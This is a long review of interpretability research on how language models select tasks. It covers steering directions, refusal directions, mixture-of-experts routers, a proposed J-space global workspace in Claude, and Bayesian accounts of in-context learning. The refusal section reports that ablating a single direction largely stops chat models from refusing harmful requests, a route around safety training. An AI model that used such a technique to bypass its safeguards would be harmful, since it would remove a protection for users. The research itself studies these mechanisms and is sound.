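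Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for switches in models without planted triggers. Their method runs a model on two versions of a prompt, such as one in English and one in Chinese, and scores every neuron in the MLPs:

importance = how far the neuron pushes the output toward the behavior × how much its activity changes between the two versions

Neuron ablation did not find a switch for language. Ablating as many as 200 of the top neurons never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese, but adding a direction to the residual stream did. The researchers computed this direction by averaging the output vectors of five common Chinese characters and subtracting the average for five common English words. They added it to the state at the last token as the model wrote each new one. In Qwen3-4B, this switched the answer from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts.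 The change was abrupt, with no effect below a strength of about 30 and nearly every answer in Chinese above 40.

The effect also depended on the layer where the direction was added. For the question "What is the capital of France?", adding it at the start of the network produced repeated characters, and adding it at layer 12 produced an answer about Belgium. At layers 18 and 19, the model said in fluent Chinese that the capital was Paris. From layer 22 on, it answered in English as usual.

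An abrupt change in the output does not require anything like a switch inside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best English word leads the best Chinese word by 6 points, and that each unit of strength reduces the lead by 0.2:

lead of English = 6 − 0.2 × strength

English's lead over Chinese shrinks steadily as the strength increases, but a model that always writes its top-scoring word stays in English until the strength reaches 30, then switches completely to Chinese. Once it has written a few Chinese characters, they make further Chinese more likely.

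There is some evidence that language is a matter of degree inside the model. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, gave ten models questions that mix two languages, such as an English sentence containing a Korean book title, or a Korean sentence containing an English one. For each, they compared the model's internal state with its states for the same question entirely in English and entirely in the other language:

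anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other version

The bias averaged +0.25 when the sentence had English grammar and −0.32 when it had the other language's grammar. The models also answered less accurately in the second case. Some of this difference reflects how many words came from each language, but it remained among questions with a balanced mix. But the study measured how models represent a question, and a model could represent its input by degrees and still choose its output language abruptly.

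### Choices without a switch

The Chinese direction worked in only three of the 19 models that Liu and colleagues tested. In Gemma-3-4B it failed at every layer. The paper reports failure in all five Llama models but elsewhere describes their output language as steerable. It lists three conditions for success: training on both languages, a moderate contribution from the last layer, and a behavior that a single direction can represent. The third condition is nearly circular, because the main evidence that a single direction represents the behavior is that adding the direction works.

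Liu and colleagues also tried to find directions that would switch models between a direct answer and step-by-step reasoning, between explaining and writing code, between two ways of doing arithmetic, and between right and wrong facts. None of these directions changed the model's behavior, but the researchers tested strengths only up to 30, about where the language direction was just starting to work. They then tried directions computed from the model's internal states, at strengths up to 100. They again found no effect on arithmetic, but problems with the automatic scoring made the other three results hard to interpret. So there is fairly good evidence that arithmetic in Qwen3-4B has no simple switch of this kind, and weaker evidence that code, facts and step-by-step reasoning have none.

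### Refusing a request

The best-known mode switch makes a model refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each chat model they tested had a single direction that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

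This direction also passes a test that the "unknown entity" feature failed. When Che and Li set the direction to its average value during refusals, refusals rose by 29 percentage points, so it works within its natural range. Reducing it at a single location lowered refusals by only about 6 points, so refusal does not depend on one place in the network, even if one direction describes much of it.

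Later work has found more than one refusal direction. A 2025 study that Che and Li cite describes "concept cones", which are families of directions that affect refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague.

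Yet steering along any of the different directions had much the same effect, reducing harmful answers but increasing refusals of harmless requests. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of features that all the directions share. Other features are specific to a category and shape how the model words its refusal. The 2024 result may therefore hold for the decision to refuse but not for the whole behavior. Refusal is also a partial exception to the picture of separate switches, because the shared core serves several kinds of refusal with different triggers.

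### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

All of these switches are by-products of training, and researchers have to search for them. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, contain a selection mechanism that engineers designed. Many of their layers have several alternative MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small router in each of these layers selects which experts process each token, so the model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time.

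In a common design, top-k routing, the router multiplies the token's state x by a matrix R to get a score for every expert. It keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights that add up to one, and mixes the outputs of those experts:

scores = Rx

output = g₁E₁(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

Here E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts and g₁ to gₖ are their weights. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the layer uses only the first two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

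A router could in principle select the task, because its input can contain information about the task. But it chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, and training usually favors spreading tokens evenly over the experts, which makes the router less likely to send a very common task to a single expert. The router also doesn't control the attention heads, which carry most of the task information described in earlier sections.

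The evidence suggests that routers respond more to words and grammar than to tasks. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) examined a model that uses two of eight experts in each layer. They saw no clear link between experts and topics. For example, the model used its experts in nearly the same proportions for biology papers as for philosophy papers. Routing did follow syntax to some extent, with the same experts handling the indentation in code. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that their routers' choices depended mostly on the token itself and very little on its context. Such a router would send the word "fast" to mostly the same experts whether the task was to translate it or to give its antonym.

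Language has a clearer effect on routing. Bandarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that routing differs between languages in the early and late layers but is much more similar in the middle ones. We would expect this if the early and late layers process the words of a particular language and the middle layers process meaning. These studies cover only a few open models, and experts might specialize more in newer designs that have many more of them.

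### How the switches might be coordinated

Separate switches explain why a model can do one thing right and a closely related thing wrong. A model can represent that an entity is invented and still answer a question about it, because that representation is only loosely connected to the components that produce an apology. Separate switches also explain why steering works for output language in Qwen3-4B but not for arithmetic. They do well on the last of the four tests for an executive, since changing them changes behavior, but mostly fail the second, because each serves one kind of choice.

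It is less clear how the switches produce coherent behavior together. If someone asks in English for a reply in Chinese about a person the model has never heard of, the model has to change its language and also decline to answer. Part of the explanation may be addition. In the question about Batkin, some features raised the score for naming a sport, others raised the score for apologizing, and the apology had the higher total. Claude needed only these totals to choose between the two, much as in the race between possible actions that Verbruggen and colleagues proposed for people. But addition does not explain how a written instruction, such as "reply in Chinese unless the question is about cooking", sets the right switch.

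The switches also interact. Liu and colleagues found that adding the Chinese direction changed how strongly Qwen3-4B leaned toward refusing harmful requests. In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, ablating 20 neurons stopped the model from giving up a correct answer when a user challenged it, which it had done on 37% of 30 questions before the ablation. But ablating only ten of these neurons also stopped it from correcting false claims in a user's first message. The neurons seem to make the model second-guess whatever has just been stated, which helps when the user has made a false claim and hurts when the model has given a correct answer.

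If a common internal state sets all the switches, selection could still be fairly central, but further upstream than these experiments measured. A researcher could test this by changing the representation of an instruction in one place and recording several switches at once. If language, format and willingness to answer all changed to fit the new instruction, the switches would have a common source. If each needed its own intervention, the case for separate switches would be much stronger.

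## The view that flexible behavior runs through a shared workspace

A common internal state could set all these switches only if many parts of the network read from it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence for such widely shared states in Claude. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a small set of internal states, called the J-space, that correspond to words and that the model uses for reasoning it does not write down.

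The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed to explain consciousness. On this theory, the brain has many specialized processors, such as those for vision, speech and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors. People can then report it, hold it in mind and use it for whatever they are doing. Routine processing, such as keeping one's balance or parsing a sentence, happens outside the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether language models have something that works this way, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

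### Reading a state as words

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently than in the last one. The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) corrects for this by measuring how a state affects the final layer. Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the state h at layer ℓ and position t. The final-layer states at that position and at later ones then change slightly too, and the Jacobian is the table of these effects, number by number. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

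J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

They then scored every word in the vocabulary, using a matrix U whose rows are the words' output vectors:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h))

"Norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result ranks words by how strongly the state disposes the model to say them, now or later. The method averages Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix this general disposition with effects specific to that prompt. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

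Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more words than the state has dimensions, so J-lens vectors could together build almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can build with positive weights. An actual state lies only partly in this space:

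state = J-space part + remainder

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, about 25 vectors were typically active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's states. The J-space had meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lens produced mostly noise, and in later layers it produced mostly the next word.

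Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were readable at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. But when all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were readable after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The vectors seem to have represented the category together.

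### Swapping a step the model does not write down

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in Claude's middle layers. The researchers exchanged the strengths of two J-lens vectors and left the rest of the state alone. With invented numbers, the swap is:

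before: h = 3 × v(spider) + 0.5 × v(ant) + rest

after: h = 0.5 × v(spider) + 3 × v(ant) + rest

Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The new answer matched the swapped-in word in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Claude seems to use "spider" before it has computed 8, because swapping the intermediate word from "spider" to "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the swap had worked only because the vector for "ant" happened to overlap with the vector for "6", it would have inserted the answer directly, and both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

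The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate word without the J-lens, by averaging Claude's states on other prompts that imply the word. They split it into its J-space part, which explained about 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part produced the expected answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, success fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from changing the J-space in later layers.

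### One swap for several questions

A shared workspace should let many operations use the same representation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

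This is a good argument, but the swap worked less consistently across the full set of tests than the example suggests. The researchers tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question about each. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly present, so there was little to swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that does not match the J-lens vectors for number words.

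The model's weights also suggest a broadcasting role. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The researchers identified "broadcast heads", attention heads that copy J-lens vectors from one token position to another. In one experiment, they injected a concept into Claude's states and asked it to report what it noticed. Ablating the top 1% of broadcast heads reduced the share of trials in which Claude named the concept from 54% to 9%. On ordinary text, however, the ablation changed Claude's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

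### Behavior that does not need the J-space

Global workspace theory also predicts that routine processing does not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages and asked questions that depended on the language of the text. With a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the tokens of the question. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" was readable in the J-space during all these tasks, so a word can be present there without affecting what the model does.

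The swap covered only the question, so the states at the passage's own tokens still contained "Spanish", and Claude could attend to them as it wrote. The experiment therefore does not show that fluent continuation is independent of the J-space everywhere.

A test with line lengths avoids this problem. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, Claude has to track how many characters each line contains. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers were readable in the J-space. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position did not move the line break. But when Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers were readable in the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

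These results also distinguish the J-space from a mode switch. Liu and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's output language by adding a direction to its residual stream. In Claude, replacing the name of the language in the J-space changed the model's statements about the text but not its output language. The models and interventions differ, but recognizing a text's language and choosing which language to write in could well depend on different mechanisms.

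The researchers also ablated the J-space more broadly. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was likely to say next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

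Any damage to a model tends to hurt harder tasks more, which may explain part of this pattern. After ablation, Claude's performance on math problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace what the model would otherwise keep in its J-space. But writing out steps also makes a problem easier, so the targeted swaps are better evidence than the ablations.

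### Whether the J-space selects the task

In most of these experiments, the swap changes what the task operates on but not the task itself. When "ant" replaces "spider", Claude still gives a number of legs, and when "China" replaces "France", it still names a capital if asked for one. Something must represent "number of legs" or "capital of", but the experiments do not identify it. The test that comes closest to changing the task swapped "repeat" and "switch", which reversed Claude's choice between two options.

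Words that describe the task sometimes appear in the J-space. While Claude counted to five, the J-lens showed "counting", along with "halfway" and "done". In another test, Claude was asked to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. "Arithmetic" and "math" were readable in earlier layers than "nine" and "seven". This suggests that the model represents the kind of operation before its results, but the researchers did not swap "arithmetic" for another operation to see whether Claude would perform that one instead.

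There is better evidence that the task determines what enters the J-space. Claude read the same passage after being asked one of two questions. When it was asked to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" was never readable in its J-space. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in its J-space at three positions in the passage. Only the question differed, so the model must have used it to determine what to represent as it read. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that does this.

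On this evidence, the J-space resembles the short-term store in Baddeley and Hitch's model of memory more than the central executive. It holds information that many tasks can use, but another process has already determined which information the current task needs.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that the J-space helps to control behavior. Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early part of the workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country when asked to, but Claude named it about five times as often when asked for a different one. Claude apparently needs to represent the word to suppress it. But the instruction to avoid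 the word must also act on that representation, and the ablation does not show how.

### Whether function vectors can be read as words

If tasks pass through the J-space, function vectors should be readable as words. Gurnee and colleagues say, in a single sentence on earlier work, that function and task vectors are interpretable in this way. They add that a few attention heads carry these vectors, at depths similar to those of their broadcast heads.

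Nadaf's evidence seems to contradict this, because the steering vectors often decoded to incoherent words. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to the vectors, on average only 0.3 to 3.5% of the top 50 words were correct answers to the task. The vector for giving a word's first letter was a partial exception. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 82% of that vector's top words were single characters, though not the specific letters required.

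Nadaf also checked whether a better decoder could find the answers in the states of unsteered models. A version of the tuned lens, which learns to correct the scale and offset of each dimension, recovered only one of 14 cases in which steering worked but the logit lens failed. (The main analysis counts ten such cases.) A more flexible probe gave no clear evidence that the states encode the colors of objects. It had the right color among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time in all six models, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored at least as well because the task involves so few colors.

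Results were more mixed in steered models. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, steering raised the share of object colors readable with the logit lens from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 8% of capital cities were readable with the lens after steering, although the steered model named the right capital 88% of the time. Nadaf's looser scoring of steering may explain this gap, since Llama may often have written another word first and named the capital a few tokens later.

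Nadaf's vectors do work across different wordings, which a shared workspace would require. In the base version of Llama, antonym vectors were 74% accurate both on the wording they came from and on others. So a vector that can't be read as words can still carry a task in a form that works for many prompts.

But these results do not refute the remark by Gurnee and colleagues. Nadaf did not use the J-lens, and looked for answers such as "Paris" rather than words that describe the task, such as "capital". The lexical task heads that Yang, Li and colleagues found did decode to task words. The findings could also be compatible because Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers, before the depth at which the J-space has meaningful content in Claude. To test this, an experimenter could insert a function vector at an early layer and apply the J-lens to later ones. If "capital" appeared there, and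 removing it stopped the model from naming capitals, the task would pass through the J-space.

### Replication in an open model

Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment on the research. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) is convinced by the evidence that models keep intermediate results in some shared "cognitive space". Nanda regards the J-space as a rough approximation of that space, partly because the J-lens can find only concepts that match a single token.

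Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps between languages worked, and swapping the item the model had been asked to think of had a weak effect on its report. But the experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed. Nanda says this could be due to errors in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. To answer "the capital of the country that makes champagne", a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities, without identifying France as a separate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate word had an earlier effect, which counts against this explanation. But the best evidence for unspoken steps in factual recall comes from a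 model whose weights are not public.

Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding the algorithms that use them, and places the J-lens firmly in the first group. But Nanda's team may have found a variable that describes an algorithm. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The J-lens detected these tokens when Qwen read ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that looked like prose until the line break. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun, but when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead.

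If the tokens represent a decision to work out the meaning, they come closer to a task than "spider" or "France" does. But the evidence is preliminary. The researchers tested only two hand-picked prompts of each kind, and ablating the tokens instead of steering away from them had little effect. The tokens may also reflect confusion without helping to resolve it.

### Objections from consciousness research

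Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, and Lionel Naccache call the J-space a landmark finding but note several differences from the brain. In people, a stimulus that reaches awareness triggers a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity known as ignition. A stimulus near the threshold of awareness may trigger ignition on one occasion and not on another. Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft of the Anthropic paper did not demonstrate such ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment with ambiguous inputs, in which Claude's states settled abruptly on one interpretation near the start of the workspace layers. They also found that holding a concept in mind made Claude somewhat worse at mental arithmetic, which is evidence of limited capacity.

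Another difference is that recurrent loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that this may matter less than it seems, because successive layers can carry out a series of steps and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass.

A transformer may also have less need to sustain a task state, since its attention heads can retrieve earlier states directly. Consistent with this, Li, Campbell and colleagues found that usable task representations form just before an answer and are mostly absent between answers. A person cannot retrieve earlier states this way and has to keep the goal in mind. The lack of a sustained task state in a model is therefore only weak evidence that it has no control mechanism.

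The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, arguing that the account is close to unfalsifiable as a theory of consciousness. It identifies conscious contents by what a model is disposed to report, and reports are also the usual evidence for consciousness, so the evidence can never contradict the theory. Hoel adds that much of the same structure appears even with the logit lens, a more direct measure of what a model is about to output. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their reason for excluding the last layers from the workspace was somewhat post hoc.

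This objection is weaker against the narrower claim about how Claude reasons. A state that disposes a model to say "spider" need not be the one it uses to work out the number of legs, so the swaps could have failed. The line-length experiment also shows that information can affect the output without being readable in the J-space. Hoel accepts that reportable information may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

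Hoel's other point is more relevant to whether the workspace is a general feature of language models. In Sonnet 4.5, comparing J-lens vectors across layers reveals three fairly distinct blocks, with the workspace in the middle. An outside analysis of open models did not find these blocks, though Hoel cautions that it is early work and not an exact replication. Nanda's team found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, and Gurnee and colleagues also report more gradual transitions in some models. The boundaries of the J-space may therefore be much less definite in other models.

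### Using information or passing on an answer

Even if information passes through a workspace, it may not be clear where the model computes the answer. The workspace might carry a fact that later components use to compute the answer, or an answer that they only pass on. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a test to distinguish these cases. The test uses two modules, one with information about who holds each object and the other with information about where each person is.

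Suppose the question is "Where is the football?" In the run being tested, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second run, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenter takes the first module's message from the second run and inserts it into the run being tested. The answer then shows what the other module did with it:

- "room" means that it ignored the message;
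- "kitchen" means that the message contained a finished answer, which it passed on;
- "hospital" means that the message identified Bill, and the module looked up Bill's location in its own memory.

If Bill were in the same place in both runs, as in many patching experiments, the last two outcomes would look the same.

He and Wu built small language models in which all communication between modules goes through a workspace. Inserting the message produced the combined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. But the result depended on training. Two models with the same architecture but different training data behaved identically under ablation and ordinary patching, yet differed in the new test: one passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the combined answer in all 512. In another design, the modules barely used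 the workspace. Finding a workspace in a model therefore does not establish how the model uses it.

He and Wu also adapted the test to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary transformer. The model had to produce a name and then look it up in a table of codes. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They have not tested the J-space, which they call the natural next target. The France-to-China swap already makes it less likely that the J-space simply passes information on, because it led to "Beijing", "Chinese" or "Asia" depending on the question.

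A similar test could show whether the J-space carries the task as well as its input. An experimenter could ask a model for the opposite of "fast", but replace its J-space contents with those from a prompt asking for the French word for "cold". If the model still answered "slow", that would mean the replacement had no effect, while "froid" would mean it had carried over the other prompt's answer. "Hot" would mean the J-space had supplied the word "cold" but not the task. "Rapide" would mean it had supplied the task of translating into French, which the model then applied to "fast".

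## What decides when a prompt supports two tasks

In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, old → ancien, fast →", three demonstrations give antonyms and one gives a French translation, so both "slow" and "rapide" have some support. Settling such conflicts is the third of the four tests for an executive, and the one that best distinguishes an executive from a set of reflexes, each triggered by its own cue. But a model could also settle them by adding up the evidence for each task, with no part of the network devoted to choosing.

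### Weighing tasks by evidence

The standard account without a selector comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A model that predicts text does better if it can infer what kind of document it is reading. In a list of short biographies, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. On this account, demonstrations are also clues to a hidden "concept" behind the text. For separate tasks t, demonstrations D, a query x and an answer y, the prediction is:

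p(y | x, D) = Σ p(t | D) × p(y | x, t), over all tasks t

Every task contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable the task is given the demonstrations. Bayes' rule supplies the weights, up to a constant that makes them add up to one:

p(t | D) ∝ p(t) × p(D | t)

Here p(t) is the prior, the task's probability before any demonstrations, and p(D | t) is the probability of seeing these demonstrations if t is the task.

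Suppose that antonyms and translation start out equally likely, and that each demonstration favors its own task by 4 to 1. The three antonym pairs each multiply the odds by 4, and the translation pair divides them by 4:

odds of antonyms = 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 16 to 1

The antonym task then has a weight of 94%. If each task gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the other task's answer a probability of 0, "slow" gets 0.85 and "rapide" gets 0.05.

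As demonstrations of one task accumulate, the weights of the others shrink exponentially, so that task comes to dominate the calculation without a separate step to pick it. After ten consistent pairs, the odds in its favor are about a million to one. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions then approach the best possible ones, as long as the demonstrations distinguish the tasks clearly enough to outweigh their unnatural format. The proof assumes artificial data and a model that has fitted its training data perfectly. In their experiments, LSTMs, an older kind of network, also learned in context. The theory therefore describes what a good predictor should output but leaves open how a transformer computes it.

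### Several tasks at once

If the formula is roughly right, a model given mixed demonstrations should divide its probability among the tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *EVERYTHING EVERYWHERE ALL AT ONCE*, tested three large models on prompts with 20 demonstrations of each of several tasks. In one prompt, the demonstrations gave the answers to addition problems in numerals, English, French or Spanish, and the query was "91 + 83 →". Llama 3 70B carried out all four tasks in a single pass through the network, giving the correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%.

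The uneven split could reflect a prior toward tasks that are more common in training data, or it could reflect differences in difficulty. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, all three models assigned almost no probability to the last letter.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model to retrieve one character from a string of eight, with only one task in each training prompt. When they later mixed demonstrations of two tasks, the output probabilities roughly followed the proportions in the mix. This does not fit the simple formula, under which 12 demonstrations of one task and 8 of another, each favoring its own task by 4 to 1, should give odds of 256 to 1 rather than 3 to 2. A Bayesian account could allow the task to change from one demonstration to the next, but the small model never saw such prompts in training. It seems more likely that the network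 averages over the demonstrations, which would fit the finding that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of their contributions.

In Llama 3 8B, task vectors from prompts with mixed demonstrations lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. Inserting a blend of two task vectors also made the model assign probability to both tasks' answers. But the blend gave more probability to irrelevant answers than mixed demonstrations did, so blending explains only part of the effect of mixed demonstrations.

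After the first token, the model tends to continue with only one task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". A procedure outside the network chooses each token, either by drawing one at random according to the model's probabilities or by taking the most probable one. When two tasks have similar weights, a random draw can decide which one the model performs. Suppose the procedure draws "ciento", the start of the Spanish answer. That token becomes part of the input for the next pass, and it is strong evidence for Spanish. If Spanish had half the weight of numerals, but "ciento" is 1,000 times as probable under Spanish, then Spanish now has 500 times the weight of numerals.

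### Sudden changes from gradual evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used this to put demonstrations and steering on one scale. They propose that steering shifts the prior, while demonstrations add evidence:

log odds = starting bias + a × steering strength + b × N^(1 − α)

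N is the number of demonstrations, and a, b and α are fitted constants. With α between 0 and 1, each further demonstration adds less than the one before, whereas in the simple formula all demonstrations count equally.

The probability is an S-shaped function of the log odds, so it barely changes while one behavior is much more likely than the other and changes quickly near even odds. Steering can therefore change the output abruptly without any switch inside the model, as with output language. In Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The main tests used five sets of yes-or-no questions that the model could answer in line with a particular personality or outlook.

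This is good evidence that the two influences add together, but weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference, because any mechanism that sums support for two options and turns the total into a probability would produce similar curves.

### When one demonstration outweighs seven

A model that weighs evidence evenly should mostly ignore one example that conflicts with the rest. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to infer an arithmetic operation, or the meanings of invented words, from demonstrations. The researchers then changed one demonstration to follow a different rule, such as multiplication instead of addition.

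Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. It fell even when seven correct demonstrations outnumbered the stray one, although the correct rule should have led by 4,096 to 1 if each demonstration favored its rule by 4 to 1. When the stray demonstration turned a correct arithmetic answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the stray rule 81% of the time. The size of the drop also depended on the stray demonstration's position in the list, which would not matter if all demonstrations counted equally.

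Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, while the logit lens showed clear support for either rule only in late layers. The two rules were still competing near the end of the network, where the correct rule had a probability of 39% and the stray rule 22%. Without the stray example, those probabilities were 53% and 0%.

Jiao and colleagues traced the errors to two groups of attention heads. Heads in early and middle layers, which they call vulnerability heads, attend too much to certain positions and react strongly when the example there is wrong. Susceptible heads, in late layers, then reduce support for the correct rule. Ablating a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%, and ablating the vulnerability heads also reduced the susceptible heads' support for the stray rule. Neither group is a good candidate for the mechanism that chooses between the rules, because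 the model chooses better without them.

### Overriding the demonstrations

If the model chooses between the demonstrated tasks while forming its task vector, the demonstrations should have little further effect on that choice once the vector exists. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving a model demonstrations of task A and replacing the state at the final arrow with the task vector for task B.

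| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no insertion | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalize the letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of the list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations and recover task A from them, but they mostly did not. However, overwriting the state removed whatever it contained about task A, so the experimenter had already decided which task it carried. The result shows that later layers mostly take the task from this state, but it does not show how two tasks compete to determine the state's contents.

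### Retrieving a known task or working out a new one

The Bayesian formula covers only the tasks a model already knows. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that small transformers can also infer new tasks in a different way. In one of their experiments, each training sequence consists of rolls of one loaded die, and the model has to predict the next roll without being told which die it is.

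With three familiar dice, the state in the middle layers was close to a blend:

state ≈ average state + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a part for the latest roll

The θs are task vectors for the three dice, and the βs are weights that add up to one. As the rolls accumulated, the weights closely tracked the exact Bayesian probabilities of the dice. When the researchers replaced the weights with others of their choosing, the gap between the model's predictions and those of the chosen mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 on a standard measure. Intermediate weights produce intermediate predictions, which is direct evidence for graded competition.

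Blending cannot handle most new dice. A mixture of three dice can vary in only two independent ways, while a six-sided die can vary in five, since its six probabilities must add up to one. A model can instead estimate the probabilities from how often each face has come up. Models trained on enough different dice learned to do this, using information in directions almost at right angles to the task vectors.

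Ablation separated the two modes. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated more than 100% of the model's gain from context on familiar dice, but only 12% of its gain on new ones. Removing the other directions eliminated 96% of the gain on new dice and 4% on familiar ones. These modes resemble what Pan and colleagues call task recognition and task learning, though the experiments do not identify anything that chooses between them. Which mode dominated depended on the variety of tasks in training.

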